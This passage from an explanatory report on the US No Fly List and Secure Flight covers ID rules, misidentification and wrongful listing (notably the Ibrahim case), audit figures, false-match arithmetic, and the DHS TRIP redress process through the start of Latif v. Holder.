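The identity check at the airport is meant to prevent this. An officer compares the traveller's identification with the travel details, which connects the person at the checkpoint to the Secure Flight result. In a notice about identity checks, TSA (2025) described this comparison as the last link in its prescreening.

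Adults need acceptable identification, but children under 18 do not need any for domestic flights. The rules for adults tightened on 7 May 2025, when the government began enforcing the REAL ID Act. This 2005 law sets minimum security standards for state driving licences and identity cards used for federal purposes, including boarding commercial flights. Most compliant cards have a star in an upper corner. A January 2025 rule lets TSA and other federal agencies phase in enforcement, which must be complete by 5 May 2027.

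At first, TSA did not charge travellers who lacked acceptable identification. Its staff could try to establish their identity by phone, by asking questions the traveller should be able to answer. In November 2025, TSA announced that it would replace this call centre with an automated service and charge $18. Two weeks later, TSA (2025) named the service TSA Confirm.ID and raised the fee to $45, after revising its estimates of costs and of how many people would use it. Since 1 February 2026, travellers whose licence does not meet the REAL ID standard have also had to use the service unless they have another acceptable document, according to a TSA guide (2026).

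The fee covers ten days of travel. The service uses personal details, biometric data or both to identify the traveller and find the matching Secure Flight result. Travellers who refuse to take part, or whose identity TSA cannot confirm, may not go through the checkpoint, and TSA does not refund their fee. Travellers it does identify may still face delays or extra screening.

Money Talks News' *Flying for the Holidays Without a REAL ID Costs $45* (2026) reported that the fee was still $45 in mid-November 2026. Most people do not have to pay it. TSA said in February that 95% to 99% of travellers were already showing acceptable identification. This includes a passport, a military identity card, a Global Entry card or a REAL ID licence that expired less than two years ago. PreCheck membership alone does not count because it does not come with a card.

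An expired licence may not be enough for someone like the teacher, however. The 2008 rule requires an unexpired government document to resolve a possible watchlist match, unless TSA authorises another kind. A man whose licence expired last year could therefore be unable to get the boarding pass he needs to reach the checkpoint, even if the checkpoint would accept his licence.

REAL ID makes it harder to travel under a false name with a state licence. It does not make the watchlist or the matching more accurate, and someone using a false identity can look for a weaker form of proof. The security it adds therefore depends partly on how reliably Confirm.ID and the other accepted documents establish identity. But if TSA refused everyone without a REAL ID, it would also strand people who had lost their wallets.

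### What TSA keeps, and what travellers can see

How long TSA keeps a passenger's record depends on the result of the match. Under its Secure Flight schedule, if the automatic comparison clears a passenger, TSA deletes the record within seven days after the trip ends. It keeps records of possible matches for seven years and of confirmed matches for 99 years. TSA would therefore delete the dentist's record within days of his trip, but it could keep the teacher's for seven years even though he was never on the watchlist. The short period for most passengers limits what TSA can do with old records, but it does not prevent the government from using the data for other purposes before TSA deletes it.

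The Privacy Act of 1974 generally lets Americans see the records that federal agencies hold about them and ask for corrections. In November 2007, TSA issued a rule setting out Secure Flight's exemptions from the act, which allow it to withhold watchlist results on the grounds that disclosure could reveal whom the government is investigating. The teacher can check whether the airline has his correct birth date, but he has no general right under the act to see which listed person he resembles.

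## How often does the system stop the wrong person, and does it stop the right ones?

In August 2004, Senator Edward Kennedy told a Senate hearing that he had repeatedly been delayed in boarding flights because of the No Fly List. A suspected terrorist had apparently used the alias "T. Kennedy", and the senator said it took three weeks of appeals to the Secretary of Homeland Security to clear his name. But in 2016 Timothy Healy, a former director of the Screening Center, said that Kennedy had never been on the No Fly List, and that an airline had confused him with a man on the airline's own watchlist. In both accounts, the airline mistook Kennedy for someone else.

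### Mistaken identity in the airline years

Most travellers stopped by mistake could not call a cabinet secretary for help. In 2006 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* brought together twelve men named Robert Johnson who had all had trouble at airports. Officials were probably looking for a Robert Johnson convicted of plotting to bomb a cinema and a Hindu temple in Toronto. Airlines also flagged children under five, including some babies. Checking their birth dates would have cleared them at once, but according to TSA, the routine check did not include birth dates before Secure Flight.

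Nobody knew how often the system stopped the wrong person. Airline staff and border officers could often rule out a match by looking at a passport, and GAO found in 2006 that they generally kept no count of these cases. They referred only the harder ones to the Screening Center, which received tens of thousands of names between December 2003 and January 2006, about half of them misidentifications.

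The Justice Department's inspector general published fuller figures in September 2007. By that May, officials had contacted the Center about more than 99,000 encounters at airports, borders, traffic stops and elsewhere. The person matched the watchlist in 53.4% of them and did not in 43.4%, and the Center could not tell in the rest. That is about 43,000 mistaken matches in three and a half years, not counting those that officials resolved without contacting the Center.

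More than 30,000 airline passengers had asked TSA to clear their names, according to American City & County's *Thousands wrongly on terror watch list*. The headline is misleading, because GAO found that most people who sought redress were not on the watchlist.

Complaints from recent years suggest that Secure Flight has made misidentification much rarer. HSToday's *GAO: 7 Ways to Check Your Status on the Terrorism Watchlist* summarises GAO's analysis of roughly 20,000 redress inquiries that U.S. persons made between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 of them, or 1.5%, were related to the watchlist. Many of the others came from people whom TSA had picked at random for extra screening. These inquiries are not strictly comparable with the earlier complaints, because they come only from U.S. persons and cover every kind of travel problem. But if Secure Flight misidentified people as often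 as the airlines did, there would probably have been far more than 289 watchlist cases in those 22 months.

### Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security

Better matching could not have helped Rahinah Ibrahim, because the airline correctly matched her to her own record, and that record was wrong.

Ibrahim was a Malaysian doctoral student in construction engineering at Stanford University. In November 2004, Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, filled in a watchlist nomination form for her. The instructions were to tick which of six databases should *not* include her, but he ticked the ones he wanted her in. The table is based on the account in *Ibrahim v. U.S. Dep't of Homeland Sec.* (2019) by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

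| Database | What Kelley wanted | Did he tick it? | What the form therefore did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Leave her off | No | Nominated her |
| Homeland Security's border database | Leave her off | No | Nominated her |
| Selectee List | Add her | Yes | Left her off |
| State Department's visa and passport database | Add her | Yes | Left her off |
| Lists shared with Canada and Australia | Add her | Yes | Left her off |

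Kelley interviewed Ibrahim the following month. He asked about her research, her husband, her involvement in the Muslim community, and Jemaah Islamiyah, a designated terrorist organisation that she knew of only from the news. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014), the trial judge, William Alsup, expressly did not find that Kelley had confused this group with Jemaah Islah Malaysia, a professional association with a similar name.

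On 2 January 2005, Ibrahim went to San Francisco's airport with her 14-year-old daughter to fly to Hawaii, where she was to present her doctoral research. She was recovering from a hysterectomy and needed a wheelchair. Airline staff found her name on the No Fly List and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her in a cell for about two hours. Paramedics had to come to give her medication. A Homeland Security inspector then told her officials had taken her off the list. When she returned the next day, someone told her she was either still on the list or back on it, but the airline let her fly after extra screening.

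Meanwhile, a State Department official was reviewing a stack of visa revocations. He wrote that they contained "virtually no derogatory information", but decided to go ahead because the FBI had opened investigations into the people involved. Ibrahim's student visa was in the stack, and the department revoked it on 31 January. A colleague wrote in an email that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", and guessed that she would probably qualify for a new visa. Ibrahim knew none of this when she tried to fly back to Stanford from Kuala Lumpur in March. The airline refused to let her board, and one agent told her there was a note beside her name to call the police.

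She asked TSA to review her case. Almost a year later, after she had sued, TSA replied that if any records needed correcting, officials had corrected them. It did not say whether hers were among them.

In February 2006 an official asked for her removal from every watchlist because the FBI had closed its case and found "no nexus to terrorism". The Screening Center removed her in September 2006, relisted her in March 2007 for reasons the court record does not give, and removed her again that May. In October 2009 it relisted her under a secret exception to the reasonable-suspicion standard. That listing went to the State Department's visa database but did not put her on the No Fly List. When she applied for a visa to attend her own case, a consular officer refused it and wrote "(Terrorist)" on the form.

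Her lawyers spent years fighting over whether she could sue and what the government had to disclose. In May 2013 the government told them that it had put her on the No Fly List by mistake. They learned what the mistake was in September, when they questioned Kelley under oath. Kelley had filled in the form wrongly and did not find out himself until that questioning, eight years later.

The trial that December was the first over the No Fly List. On its first day, Ibrahim's lawyers reported that an airline in Kuala Lumpur had refused to board another of her daughters, a US citizen who was due to testify. That was a government error too, though officials corrected it quickly.

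Alsup ruled in Ibrahim's favour in 2014, after the government had conceded that she had never been a threat. He held that the government had violated her right to procedural due process. He compared the effect of the 2004 error to "a bad credit report that will never go away", and ordered the government to trace and correct the error in every database that might have received it. Removing her from the central watchlist was not enough, because other agencies kept their own copies.

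He also noted that the admitted mistake made this case easier than some. He did not decide how much the government must tell someone it has listed based on real evidence. The 2009 listing remained despite the judgment, and five years later the government still had not let Ibrahim return to the United States.

The wrongly ticked boxes are a better explanation for why Ibrahim was handcuffed than for why she lost her visa. If Kelley had followed the instructions, she would probably have flown to Hawaii after a search, but she would also have been in the State Department's visa database. The suspicion about her came to nothing, so even a correctly completed form would have listed a harmless person, though with milder consequences at the airport.

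### Who paid for the case

Ibrahim's law firm, McManis Faulkner, had worked without pay in the hope of recovering its costs from the government if it won. It asked for about $3.6 million in fees and $294,000 in expenses. In October 2014 Alsup awarded about $420,000 in fees and $35,000 in expenses, roughly 12% of what the firm had requested.

In January 2019, eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit reheard the case and set the award aside. Alsup had reduced the fees partly because he counted as unsuccessful some of Ibrahim's arguments that he had never needed to rule on. The appeals court said that when a client wins everything available on one argument, the undecided arguments don't count as losses. It also told him to reconsider whether the government had acted in bad faith, this time looking at both the original listing and how it had defended the lawsuit.

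The government objected to reopening that question. The Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (2019) argued that Alsup had presided over the case for eight years before finding no bad faith, and that three appeals judges had unanimously agreed with him. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in October 2019, according to a note under *Plaintiff in first no-fly trial wins another appeal on attorneys’ fees* (2019), an article on Papers, Please!, a website that campaigns for the right to travel.

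The two sides settled the fees in November 2020 (Clough, 2020, *DHS Settles Atty Fee Fight After Losing No-Fly Dispute*). Alsup closed the case that December, nearly sixteen years after the arrest. Papers, Please!'s *Lawyers who challenged “no-fly” order finally get paid* (2020) says the settlement covered an unknown fraction of what the lawyers had spent.

### How many other records were wrong?

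One badly completed form doesn't show how common such mistakes are. The best public evidence comes from audits by the Justice Department's Inspector General, which are old but tested actual records and case files instead of relying on complaints. The first three rows below come from the September 2007 audit of the Screening Center, and the rest come from the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009).

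| What was examined | Result |
|---|---|
| 105 watchlist records that had been through routine quality checks | 38% still had errors or inconsistencies |
| The entire No Fly List, in a special review by the Screening Center | The Center cut it from 71,872 records to 34,230 |
| Watchlist records linked to complaints, of which the Center had closed 388 | 45% needed changing or deleting |
| 216 terrorism investigations at three FBI field offices | In 15%, the FBI had failed to nominate at least one suspect |
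| The closed investigations in that sample whose subjects were on the watchlist | In 8%, the FBI never removed the subject; in 72%, it failed to do so on time |
| 68,669 watchlist identities that came from the FBI | 35% were not tied to a current terrorism case |

The 38% figure measures errors in watchlist records, not the share of people on the watchlist who were innocent. In 35 of the 105 records, identifying details differed between databases. Seven records had not reached all the screening systems that needed them, and five gave officers the wrong instructions for handling the person. Errors like these mostly affect matching.

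The review of the No Fly List is stronger evidence of wrongful listing. In July 2006 a White House committee issued guidance on how to apply the list's criteria, and the Screening Center then checked every record against it. By the end of January 2007 it had concluded that the list should be cut by more than half. It recommended moving 22,412 records to the Selectee List and taking 5,086 off both lists. By the government's own reading of its criteria, officials had banned thousands of people who should have been allowed to fly, though most would have needed a search first. These figures count records, so the number of people is smaller. Some of the listings may also have been reasonable under the vaguer guidance officials had at the time.

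The 2009 audit found that agents had left some suspects off the watchlist and added others late. In the meantime, people whose names matched some of these suspects tried to cross the US border. Agents also left people on the list after closing their cases, in one instance for nearly five years. The 35% of identities without a current case comes to about 24,000. FBI policy allowed a few exceptions, so some of these may have belonged on the list, but the auditors checked a sample and found many that the FBI should have removed. The percentages from the files of the three field offices, in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis, may not hold for the whole FBI.

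The FBI had improved by the Inspector General's next audit, in March 2014. The auditors found no suspects whom agents had failed to nominate, compared with 15% of cases in 2009, according to Courthouse News. But removing some people still took about 78 days after officials decided they posed no threat. The auditors concluded that the changes had generally made the watchlist more complete, accurate and current, according to Government Executive (2014).

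In one respect, though, the government had deliberately made the No Fly List less accurate. After the attempted bombing in December 2009, it moved a group of people from its intelligence database onto the list. For some of them, it had no information suggesting personal involvement in terrorism. The Congressional Research Service reports that officials took more than two years to review these listings, and that the 2014 auditors were not confident the officials had reviewed them all.

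The newest public figures come from complaints. Of the 289 watchlist-related inquiries GAO analyzed, 88, or about 30%, ended with the person's removal. The Oversight Board found a similar rate of one-third, but the two counts cover overlapping periods and probably many of the same people. In 2005, the Screening Center completed 112 complaint reviews and removed 31 people, or 28%. Complainants may not be typical of everyone listed, but their removal rate barely changed in almost two decades of reforms.

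### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate matching system can stop mostly the wrong people if listed passengers are rare enough. Suppose 2.5 million passengers fly, 10 of them are on the list, and the system catches all 10 but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would then stop about 2,500 people who are not on the list. These numbers are illustrative, because TSA does not publish its false-match rate.

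A rate of 0.1% sounds low, but 0.1% of 2.5 million is about 2,500 people. The system therefore stops 2,510 passengers, of whom 10 are listed:

10 ÷ (10 + 2,500) ≈ 0.4%

If the false-match rate is a hundred times lower, at 0.001%, the system wrongly flags about 25 people. The share of stopped passengers who are listed rises to 29% (10 of 35), but most of the people stopped are still the wrong ones.

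This calculation leaves out a second kind of error, wrongful listing. Suppose officials should never have listed 3 of the 10. The last column below shows the share of stopped passengers whom the system matched correctly and officials had good reason to list.

| False-match rate | Unlisted people stopped | Listed people stopped | Share of stops that are listed people | Share that are rightly listed people |
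|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,500 | 10 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.001% | 25 | 10 | 29% | 20% |
| Zero | 0 | 10 | 100% | 70% |

In the bottom row, matching is perfect, but the system still wrongly stops three people every time they try to fly. Ibrahim would have been one of them. Only changing who is on the list would change the 70%. Even the seven rightly listed people may not be dangerous, because officials need only reasonable suspicion to list someone.

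Figures TSA published in December 2024 provide a check on one of these assumptions. TSA screened more than a billion passengers in a year and confirmed 8,437 matches to the watchlist. That is about 21 per 2.5 million passengers, so the assumed 10 is the right order of magnitude. But only 396 of the matches were to the No Fly List, or about one per 2.5 million. With a false-match rate of 0.001% and one genuine No Fly match per 2.5 million passengers, 25 of every 26 people stopped would be the wrong ones. To make even half the stops correct, TSA would need a false-match rate of about one in 2.5 million.

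The Inspector General found that 53.4% of referrals to the Screening Center were genuine matches, a higher share than in the arithmetic above, because officials had ruled out the easy cases before making those referrals. The arithmetic covers everyone the computer flags. Secure Flight also sorts passengers in stages, and an analyst may clear many of the 2,500 without their noticing. So the false-match rate after that review is the one that matters to travellers, while the rate before it determines how much work the analysts have.

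The European Union has published a figure closer to the first of these rates. Under its passenger-record law, airlines send booking data to a national police unit. Computers compare the data with police databases and with preset criteria for suspicious travel, and a person must review each match before the authorities act on it. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a June 2022 ruling on whether this law respected fundamental rights, the EU Court of Justice noted that reviewers had rejected at least five out of six matches in 2018 and 2019.

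So at most one European match in six survived human review, even though the system looks for serious criminals as well as terrorists and so has more people to find. The comparison with Secure Flight is rough because the European figure includes people whom the computer flagged for their travel patterns, which TSA handles separately from name matching. Surviving the review also doesn't make someone guilty. But much depends on the human check, because if the authorities had acted on the computer's matches alone, they would have been wrong about most of the people they stopped.

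### Does it stop the right people?

A high share of false alarms could still be worth tolerating if the genuine matches prevented attacks. Jon Wisham, a manager at TSA, said that Secure Flight found more known or suspected terrorists in its first few months than the airlines had found in the years before it. He credited better passenger data. The claim is plausible because the airlines had matched names inconsistently, but TSA gives no numbers for either period. Even if true, it shows only that Secure Flight is better at finding people on the list, not that those people were planning attacks.

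The same goes for the 396 matches to the No Fly List. Some of those passengers may have been on their way to commit an attack, and others may have been like Ibrahim, but the count doesn't distinguish between them. It also leaves out anyone who never booked a flight because they knew or guessed they were listed, so it would miss any attackers the list deterred.

Arrests are a poor measure of whether the system stops the right people. When the Screening Center confirms a match, it contacts the FBI, which decides whether the police should act. A match can lead to an arrest for an unrelated offence, or to surveillance that officials consider more useful than an arrest. Police can also arrest the wrong person, as when the No Fly List led directly to the arrest of a Stanford doctoral student on 2 January 2005. That mistake would count as a success in a tally of arrests. Terrorism convictions that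 began with a watchlist match would be much better evidence, provided investigators would not have caught the person anyway.

In September 2014, GAO reported that TSA's measures of Secure Flight's performance were inadequate. One of the program's goals was to identify listed passengers accurately, but TSA had no measure of how often the system got matches wrong. GAO had already recommended in 2009 that TSA test this periodically. TSA responded by setting up a Match Review Board, which met 51 times in about three and a half years, but TSA still had no such measure.

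TSA also did not keep timely and reliable records of the errors it knew about. When GAO asked, TSA compiled a list of passengers on two high-risk lists whom Secure Flight had missed between November 2010 and July 2013. The public version of GAO's report doesn't give the number. GAO also found that checkpoint officers had made mistakes in carrying out Secure Flight's decisions, and that TSA had no systematic way of finding out why. If an officer sends a passenger on the Selectee List through ordinary screening, the correct match has no effect. The Department of Homeland Security agreed with GAO's recommendations on all these points.

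Even without a measure of attacks prevented, one can ask how many the program would have to prevent to be worth its cost. Secure Flight received about $93 million in fiscal year 2014. If a successful attack on an airliner cost $5 billion in lives and damage, a figure chosen only for illustration, the program would break even by preventing one attack every 54 years. On those numbers it looks like a bargain, and a defender could add that the September 2001 attacks cost far more than $5 billion.

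A critic can fairly reply that Secure Flight deserves credit only for attacks that searches, locked cockpit doors, ordinary police work and the airlines' own matching would not have stopped. The $93 million also leaves out the cost of compiling the watchlist, what airlines spend to comply, and the cost to travellers. If each wrongful stop costs a traveller $100 in time and missed connections, a false-match rate of 0.1% among a billion passengers a year would cost $100 million, more than the program's budget. At 0.001%, it would cost $1 million. Accurate matching is therefore worth a lot of money, even if one cares only about the total cost.

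A wrongful listing is harder to value in dollars. Ibrahim could no longer visit the United States, where she had studied and had colleagues and close friends. The $100 allowed for a missed connection would be far too low for that loss. The costs and benefits of passenger matching are too uncertain to settle whether it is worthwhile, but the break-even figure suggests that the case for some form of it is reasonably good, though whether to ban a particular person is a separate question.

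### What secrecy hides

Outsiders can't do much better than this, because the government withholds the figures they would need. GAO gave Congress a fuller version of its Secure Flight report in July 2014, but the Homeland Security and Justice departments had it remove information about how well the system identifies people from the public version. Some members of Congress may therefore know the error rates, but travellers, independent researchers and most judges do not.

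TSA has a good reason to keep the rate at which Secure Flight misses listed passengers secret. If it announced that the system missed one in five, a terrorist group could work out its chances. A false-match rate is less useful to an attacker because it describes what happens to people who are not on the list. TSA has also shown that it can safely publish some totals, by disclosing how many No Fly matches it made in a year. The number of people it stopped by mistake seems no more sensitive than that.

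Even with full disclosure, the most important number, how many people on the No Fly List are dangerous, would remain uncertain because it depends on what they would have done if the government had let them fly. When someone on the list never attacks anyone, officials and critics can disagree about whether the ban stopped him or he was always harmless. Ibrahim's case was unusual because the government eventually admitted that she was not a threat.

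## What can a wrongly stopped traveller do?

A traveller who thinks officials have stopped him by mistake can apply to DHS TRIP, a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) program that opened in February 2007. Federal law requires DHS to provide a "timely and fair" process for people it has wrongly delayed or kept off a flight. Everyone uses the same form, because an applicant usually can't tell what caused the trouble.

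### A traveller who is not on the list

Alexey Volkov, the invented teacher whose name and birth date resemble a listed man's, has the easier case. He fills in the form online and sends a copy of his passport. If he is a US citizen without a passport, he can send another unexpired government document with his photograph. DHS estimates that applying takes half an hour, based on a test with five people.

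Because the teacher nearly matches a watchlist record, DHS TRIP refers his case to the Screening Center. Staff there compare his documents with the record and conclude that he is someone else. TSA adds him to its Cleared List, and his Redress Number takes effect. According to GAO, Customs and Border Protection can also create an "override record" so that its officers don't pull him aside at the border because of the same resemblance.

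The teacher has to enter the number correctly each time he books a flight. It won't spare him random searches, and since it works through airline bookings, it probably won't help if a police officer checks his name during a traffic stop. But it is a good remedy for the problem he had, because officials can fix that problem without revealing a secret or reconsidering their suspicions about anyone.

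### A traveller who is on the list

Now suppose an American engineer is on the No Fly List partly because he travelled to a region where militants train. He went there to bury his mother, but his file doesn't mention the funeral. An airline refuses to let him board, and he sends in the same form and a copy of his passport.

This time the documents confirm that he is the person in the record. The Screening Center must then decide whether he should stay on the watchlist and, if so, on the No Fly List, according to the Congressional Research Service. It consults the agency that nominated him, which may be reluctant to admit a mistake. The Center can leave his status unchanged, move him to a less serious category or remove him.

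The engineer could clear up the most important point in one sentence, but he doesn't know that anyone is asking about the trip. He might fill the form with complaints about the airline and never mention the funeral. The reviewers would have the same incomplete file.

### What the government told him before 2015

Until 2015, the engineer would have waited for the review to finish and then received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that he was on a list. It would have given no reasons and would not have said whether he could fly in future.

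Sending vague letters to everyone had some logic, because the government could keep listings secret only by keeping innocent people uncertain too. If DHS had told the teacher that he was not on the watchlist but refused to tell the engineer anything, the engineer could have guessed why.

The letter usually told travellers that they could ask a federal appeals court to review the decision. But the judges examined the government's evidence in private, without the traveller or his lawyer, so he had no chance to correct it. Judges reading the engineer's file, like the officials before them, would have learned about his trip but not about the funeral. If the judges disagreed with the government, they could send the case back for reconsideration. Even then, nobody told the traveller whether he was listed.

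### The revised procedure

The government changed the procedure after a federal court in Oregon ruled in 2014 that it violated due process. A U.S. person whom the No Fly List has kept off a flight can now go through these steps:

1. He applies to DHS TRIP as before. After the ordinary review, a letter tells him whether he is on the No Fly List and, if he is, that he may ask for more information.
2. If he asks, a second letter identifies the No Fly criterion he is supposed to meet. Where possible, it also includes an unclassified summary of the reasons.
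3. He can respond with his own evidence. The Screening Center's redress office reviews it and makes a recommendation to the Administrator of TSA.
4. The Administrator orders his removal, keeps him on the list or sends the case back to the Screening Center. The Administrator can also move him to a less restrictive list.
5. If he is still on the list, he can ask a federal appeals court to review the decision.

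In these cases, TSA's Administrator has the final say within the government on whether a name stays on the No Fly List, a power TSA otherwise lacks. This partly answers the ACLU's complaint that travellers had to plead with an office that couldn't help them. But the Administrator still relies on a recommendation from the Screening Center, which approved the listing in the first place.

How much the engineer gains depends on the summary. If it mentions the trip and its date, he can send the death certificate and his family's account of the funeral. If it mentions only "foreign travel", he may have to account for every trip he has taken. If the reasons are too sensitive to summarise, he may learn only the criterion. The standard of proof is also low, so evidence that makes it much less likely that he is dangerous may still leave officials with reasonable suspicion.

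### Who is left out

Foreigners can apply to DHS TRIP, and officials may correct or remove their records, but won't confirm whether they are listed or give them a summary of reasons. Rahinah Ibrahim, the Stanford student whom an FBI agent put on the No Fly List by mistake, lived in California on a student visa and was not a U.S. person. If the same thing happened to her today, officials following this procedure would not tell her that she was listed. Travis LeBlanc, then a member of the Oversight Board, suggested extending redress to citizens of other countries, including close allies, according to Just Security.

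The procedure also excludes Americans on the Selectee List, who can fly but face extra screening. The government has a better argument for secrecy here, because a traveller who is searched may think TSA picked him at random, while one who is refused a boarding pass has good reason to suspect that he is on a list. That argument gets weaker with every search, and someone searched on ten trips in a row has probably concluded that he is on a list.

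In other government checks, officials can sometimes give reasons without confirming a listing. When TSA refuses a transport worker a security credential, it may send a letter summarising the damaging information behind the refusal, but it doesn't say whether the worker is on the watchlist. A similar letter could help some Selectees correct mistakes. But a suspect who received one would learn that someone had been looking into him, so officials would have to withhold it in some cases.

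DHS TRIP deals only with travel, so it offers no remedy to the several people who have alleged that watchlisting led banks to freeze their accounts. Most other options offer little help either. GAO reports that agencies typically refuse to release watchlist information under the Freedom of Information Act, and that inquiries through members of Congress or the TSA ombudsman usually end up back at DHS TRIP. Inspectors general can investigate a complaint but can't change the complainant's status.

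### How many people it helps

DHS expects about 26,000 applications a year. Ten TSA employees handle them, at about 48 minutes of staff time and $65 per application. These figures exclude other agencies' work reviewing watchlist records. Very few applications have anything to do with the watchlist, so the small staff is less of a concern than it might seem.

U.S. persons filed about 11,000 applications a year in the period GAO studied, from December 2021 to September 2023. If that number has stayed about the same, more than half of today's applicants are foreigners. Of the U.S. persons' applications, 289 concerned the watchlist, with these results:

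| Result | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the person's status | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 30% |
| Misidentified, and never on the watchlist | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less serious category | 9 | 3% |

Excluding the 21 misidentified people leaves 268 who were on the watchlist, the same number of listed Americans who complained in 2022 and 2023 by the Oversight Board's count. The "roughly a third" whom the Board reported as removed are therefore probably the same 88 people, so the Board's figure does not independently confirm GAO's.

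Only 21 misidentified Americans applied, although the Board also found that 40% of people whom officials initially flag as possible matches turn out not to be on the watchlist, according to Just Security. Both figures could be right if officials clear most of these people quickly, since someone delayed for a few minutes may not bother to apply or even realise what happened.

Only nine U.S. persons used the revised procedure to ask why they were on the No Fly List. By the end of September 2023, officials had moved one of them to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open. One person appealed to the TSA Administrator and stayed on the list.

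On those numbers, the ordinary review helped far more people than the new right to reasons, but it covers the whole watchlist, and many of those 268 people may not have been on the No Fly List. Agencies may also drop a weak No Fly listing early to avoid having to justify it, in which case the nine requests understate what the change achieved.

### No overall deadline

GAO's public figures don't include how long applicants waited. When GAO finished its review in March 2025, the agencies had no overall time frames for handling watchlist complaints, including those under the revised procedure. The government had no deadline for answering the eight people with open cases, even though the law calls for a "timely" process.

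Several agencies may have to work on the same complaint. If the engineer's file contains information from the FBI and the National Security Agency, the Screening Center may need answers from both, and he has to wait for the slower one. But if an applicant also sues, an informal Center policy gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any updates that could affect his status, and some people come off the watchlist as a result.

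In March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies in a report too sensitive to publish. A public version with 20 of them followed in August. Nine of those 20 concern how long redress takes. GAO wanted the Watchlisting Advisory Council, which sets watchlisting standards, to develop overall time frames, and it wanted five agencies or offices to monitor their own. It also wanted the Screening Center to reword its requests to the National Counterterrorism Center to ask for an answer, or at least a progress report, by the due date.

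GAO also recommended that the agencies regularly review their 2007 agreement on handling redress, which they signed years before the revised procedure existed. The National Counterterrorism Center was to write standard operating procedures that reflected the redress rules.

By August 2025, the agencies had carried out only one recommendation, a modest one for the DHS intelligence office to monitor how quickly it handled complaints about people whom parts of DHS had nominated. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence said its National Counterterrorism Center was working with DHS and the Screening Center to make redress faster and more accountable.

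It is unclear how many more recommendations the agencies have adopted since. By November 2025, TSA had added questions to its two customer surveys and given applicants space to comment. These changes partly address two recommendations, which ask TSA to review the surveys and analyse the answers regularly. In July 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) highlighted three areas for DHS to concentrate on, and watchlist redress was not one of them. Its omission is weak evidence about progress, because most of the watchlist recommendations are for agencies outside DHS.

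### The Oversight Board's advice

GAO mostly asked the agencies to run the existing process properly. The Oversight Board's January 2025 report went further, recommending that the government confirm a Selectee listing to any American who has been sent for extra screening several times and files a complaint. This would limit disclosure to people who probably suspect they are listed already. The government was not yet doing this in August 2025, when GAO reported that it still confirmed only No Fly listings.

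The Board also suggested that the government consider letting lawyers with security clearances see classified evidence on their clients' behalf. The engineer's lawyer might then see the entry about the trip and know to ask about it, even if the unclassified summary left it out. In a 2014 case that wasn't about the No Fly List, a federal appeals court raised the concern that a lawyer might accidentally reveal secrets while arguing a case, although the Ninth Circuit has allowed cleared lawyers in some circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many travellers also couldn't afford such a lawyer.

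The Board soon lost the ability to press for any of this. President Trump removed its three Democratic members on 27 January 2025, four days after it released the report. That left one member, the Republican Beth Williams, on a five-seat board that needs three for a quorum. Two of the dismissed members, LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued over their removal the following month (*Complaint*, 2025).

The Board's chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, already expected to leave that week when her term ended, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Felten's term was ending too, but he could have stayed for up to another year. With him, LeBlanc and Williams, the Board would have had the three members it needed.

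Without a quorum, the Board cannot conduct formal oversight, though its staff still publish reports under rules it adopted in October 2024. An April 2026 staff report largely praised a foreign surveillance program. Civil liberties groups questioned its independence because Williams was the only member left, while a Board spokesperson called the staff reports professional, according to Nextgov.

Outside scrutiny of the watchlist has continued, with GAO publishing its report almost seven months after the removals. But GAO can only recommend changes, and Congress would have to make them compulsory. On 15 August 2025, the day after GAO's report, a House member introduced a bill to improve the accuracy of DHS's terrorism screening information. The bill was referred to a subcommittee three days later, which is the last action listed in Congress Docket's *Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency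 Act* (2025), an entry on a bill-tracking site.

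## What did the courts decide in Latif v. Holder?

The lawsuit *Latif v. Holder* led the government to start telling Americans whether they are on the No Fly List. Ten travellers, represented by ACLU lawyers, filed it in Portland, Oregon, on 30 June 2010. In 2014 a judge ruled that the government's redress procedure was unconstitutional. The government wrote a new procedure, and in 2019 an appeals court ruled against the plaintiffs who were still challenging it.

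The plaintiffs changed over the years, but the main rulings covered thirteen people, all citizens or lawful permanent residents and four of them veterans. Airlines had turned each of them away, and nobody had told them why. Ayman Latif, a former marine, was living in Egypt when an airline in Cairo refused to let him board in April 2010. He missed the evaluations he needed to keep his disability benefits, which fell from $899 a month to nothing. Stephen Persaud was stopped on his way from the Virgin Islands to Miami, and took a five-day boat trip and a four-day train ride to reach California for the birth of his child. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, an FBI agent told Persaud that the only way off the list was to "talk to us". The government did not contest these accounts at that stage, so the court assumed they were true.

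### Two years to find the right court

The government first argued that the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong court. A federal statute sends challenges to TSA's orders directly to an appeals court, which normally reviews the agency's file and doesn't hear witnesses. Because TSA ran DHS TRIP, the redress program, Judge Anna Brown accepted the argument and dismissed the case in May 2011.

The Ninth Circuit reversed her decision in July 2012. Judge Richard Tallman (2012), in *Latif v. Holder*, reasoned that TSA was "merely a conduit" for complaints, while the Screening Center held the classified evidence and decided who stayed on the list. Under the statute, an appeals court could only change TSA's orders or send the case back to TSA, which could neither give reasons nor remove anyone. The plaintiffs could therefore go to the district court. Tallman also recorded that the government was "stymied"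 at the hearing when the judges asked the simple question of what Americans should do if they believe they are wrongly on the list.

### How Judge Brown applied the Mathews test

Back in Portland, Brown had to decide how much process the Constitution required. She used the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about ending a man's disability benefits. A court weighs three things:

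1. The private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards.

The test has no formula or fixed weights. A large private interest isn't enough to decide a case, because extra procedure helps little if mistakes are rare or the procedure wouldn't catch them.

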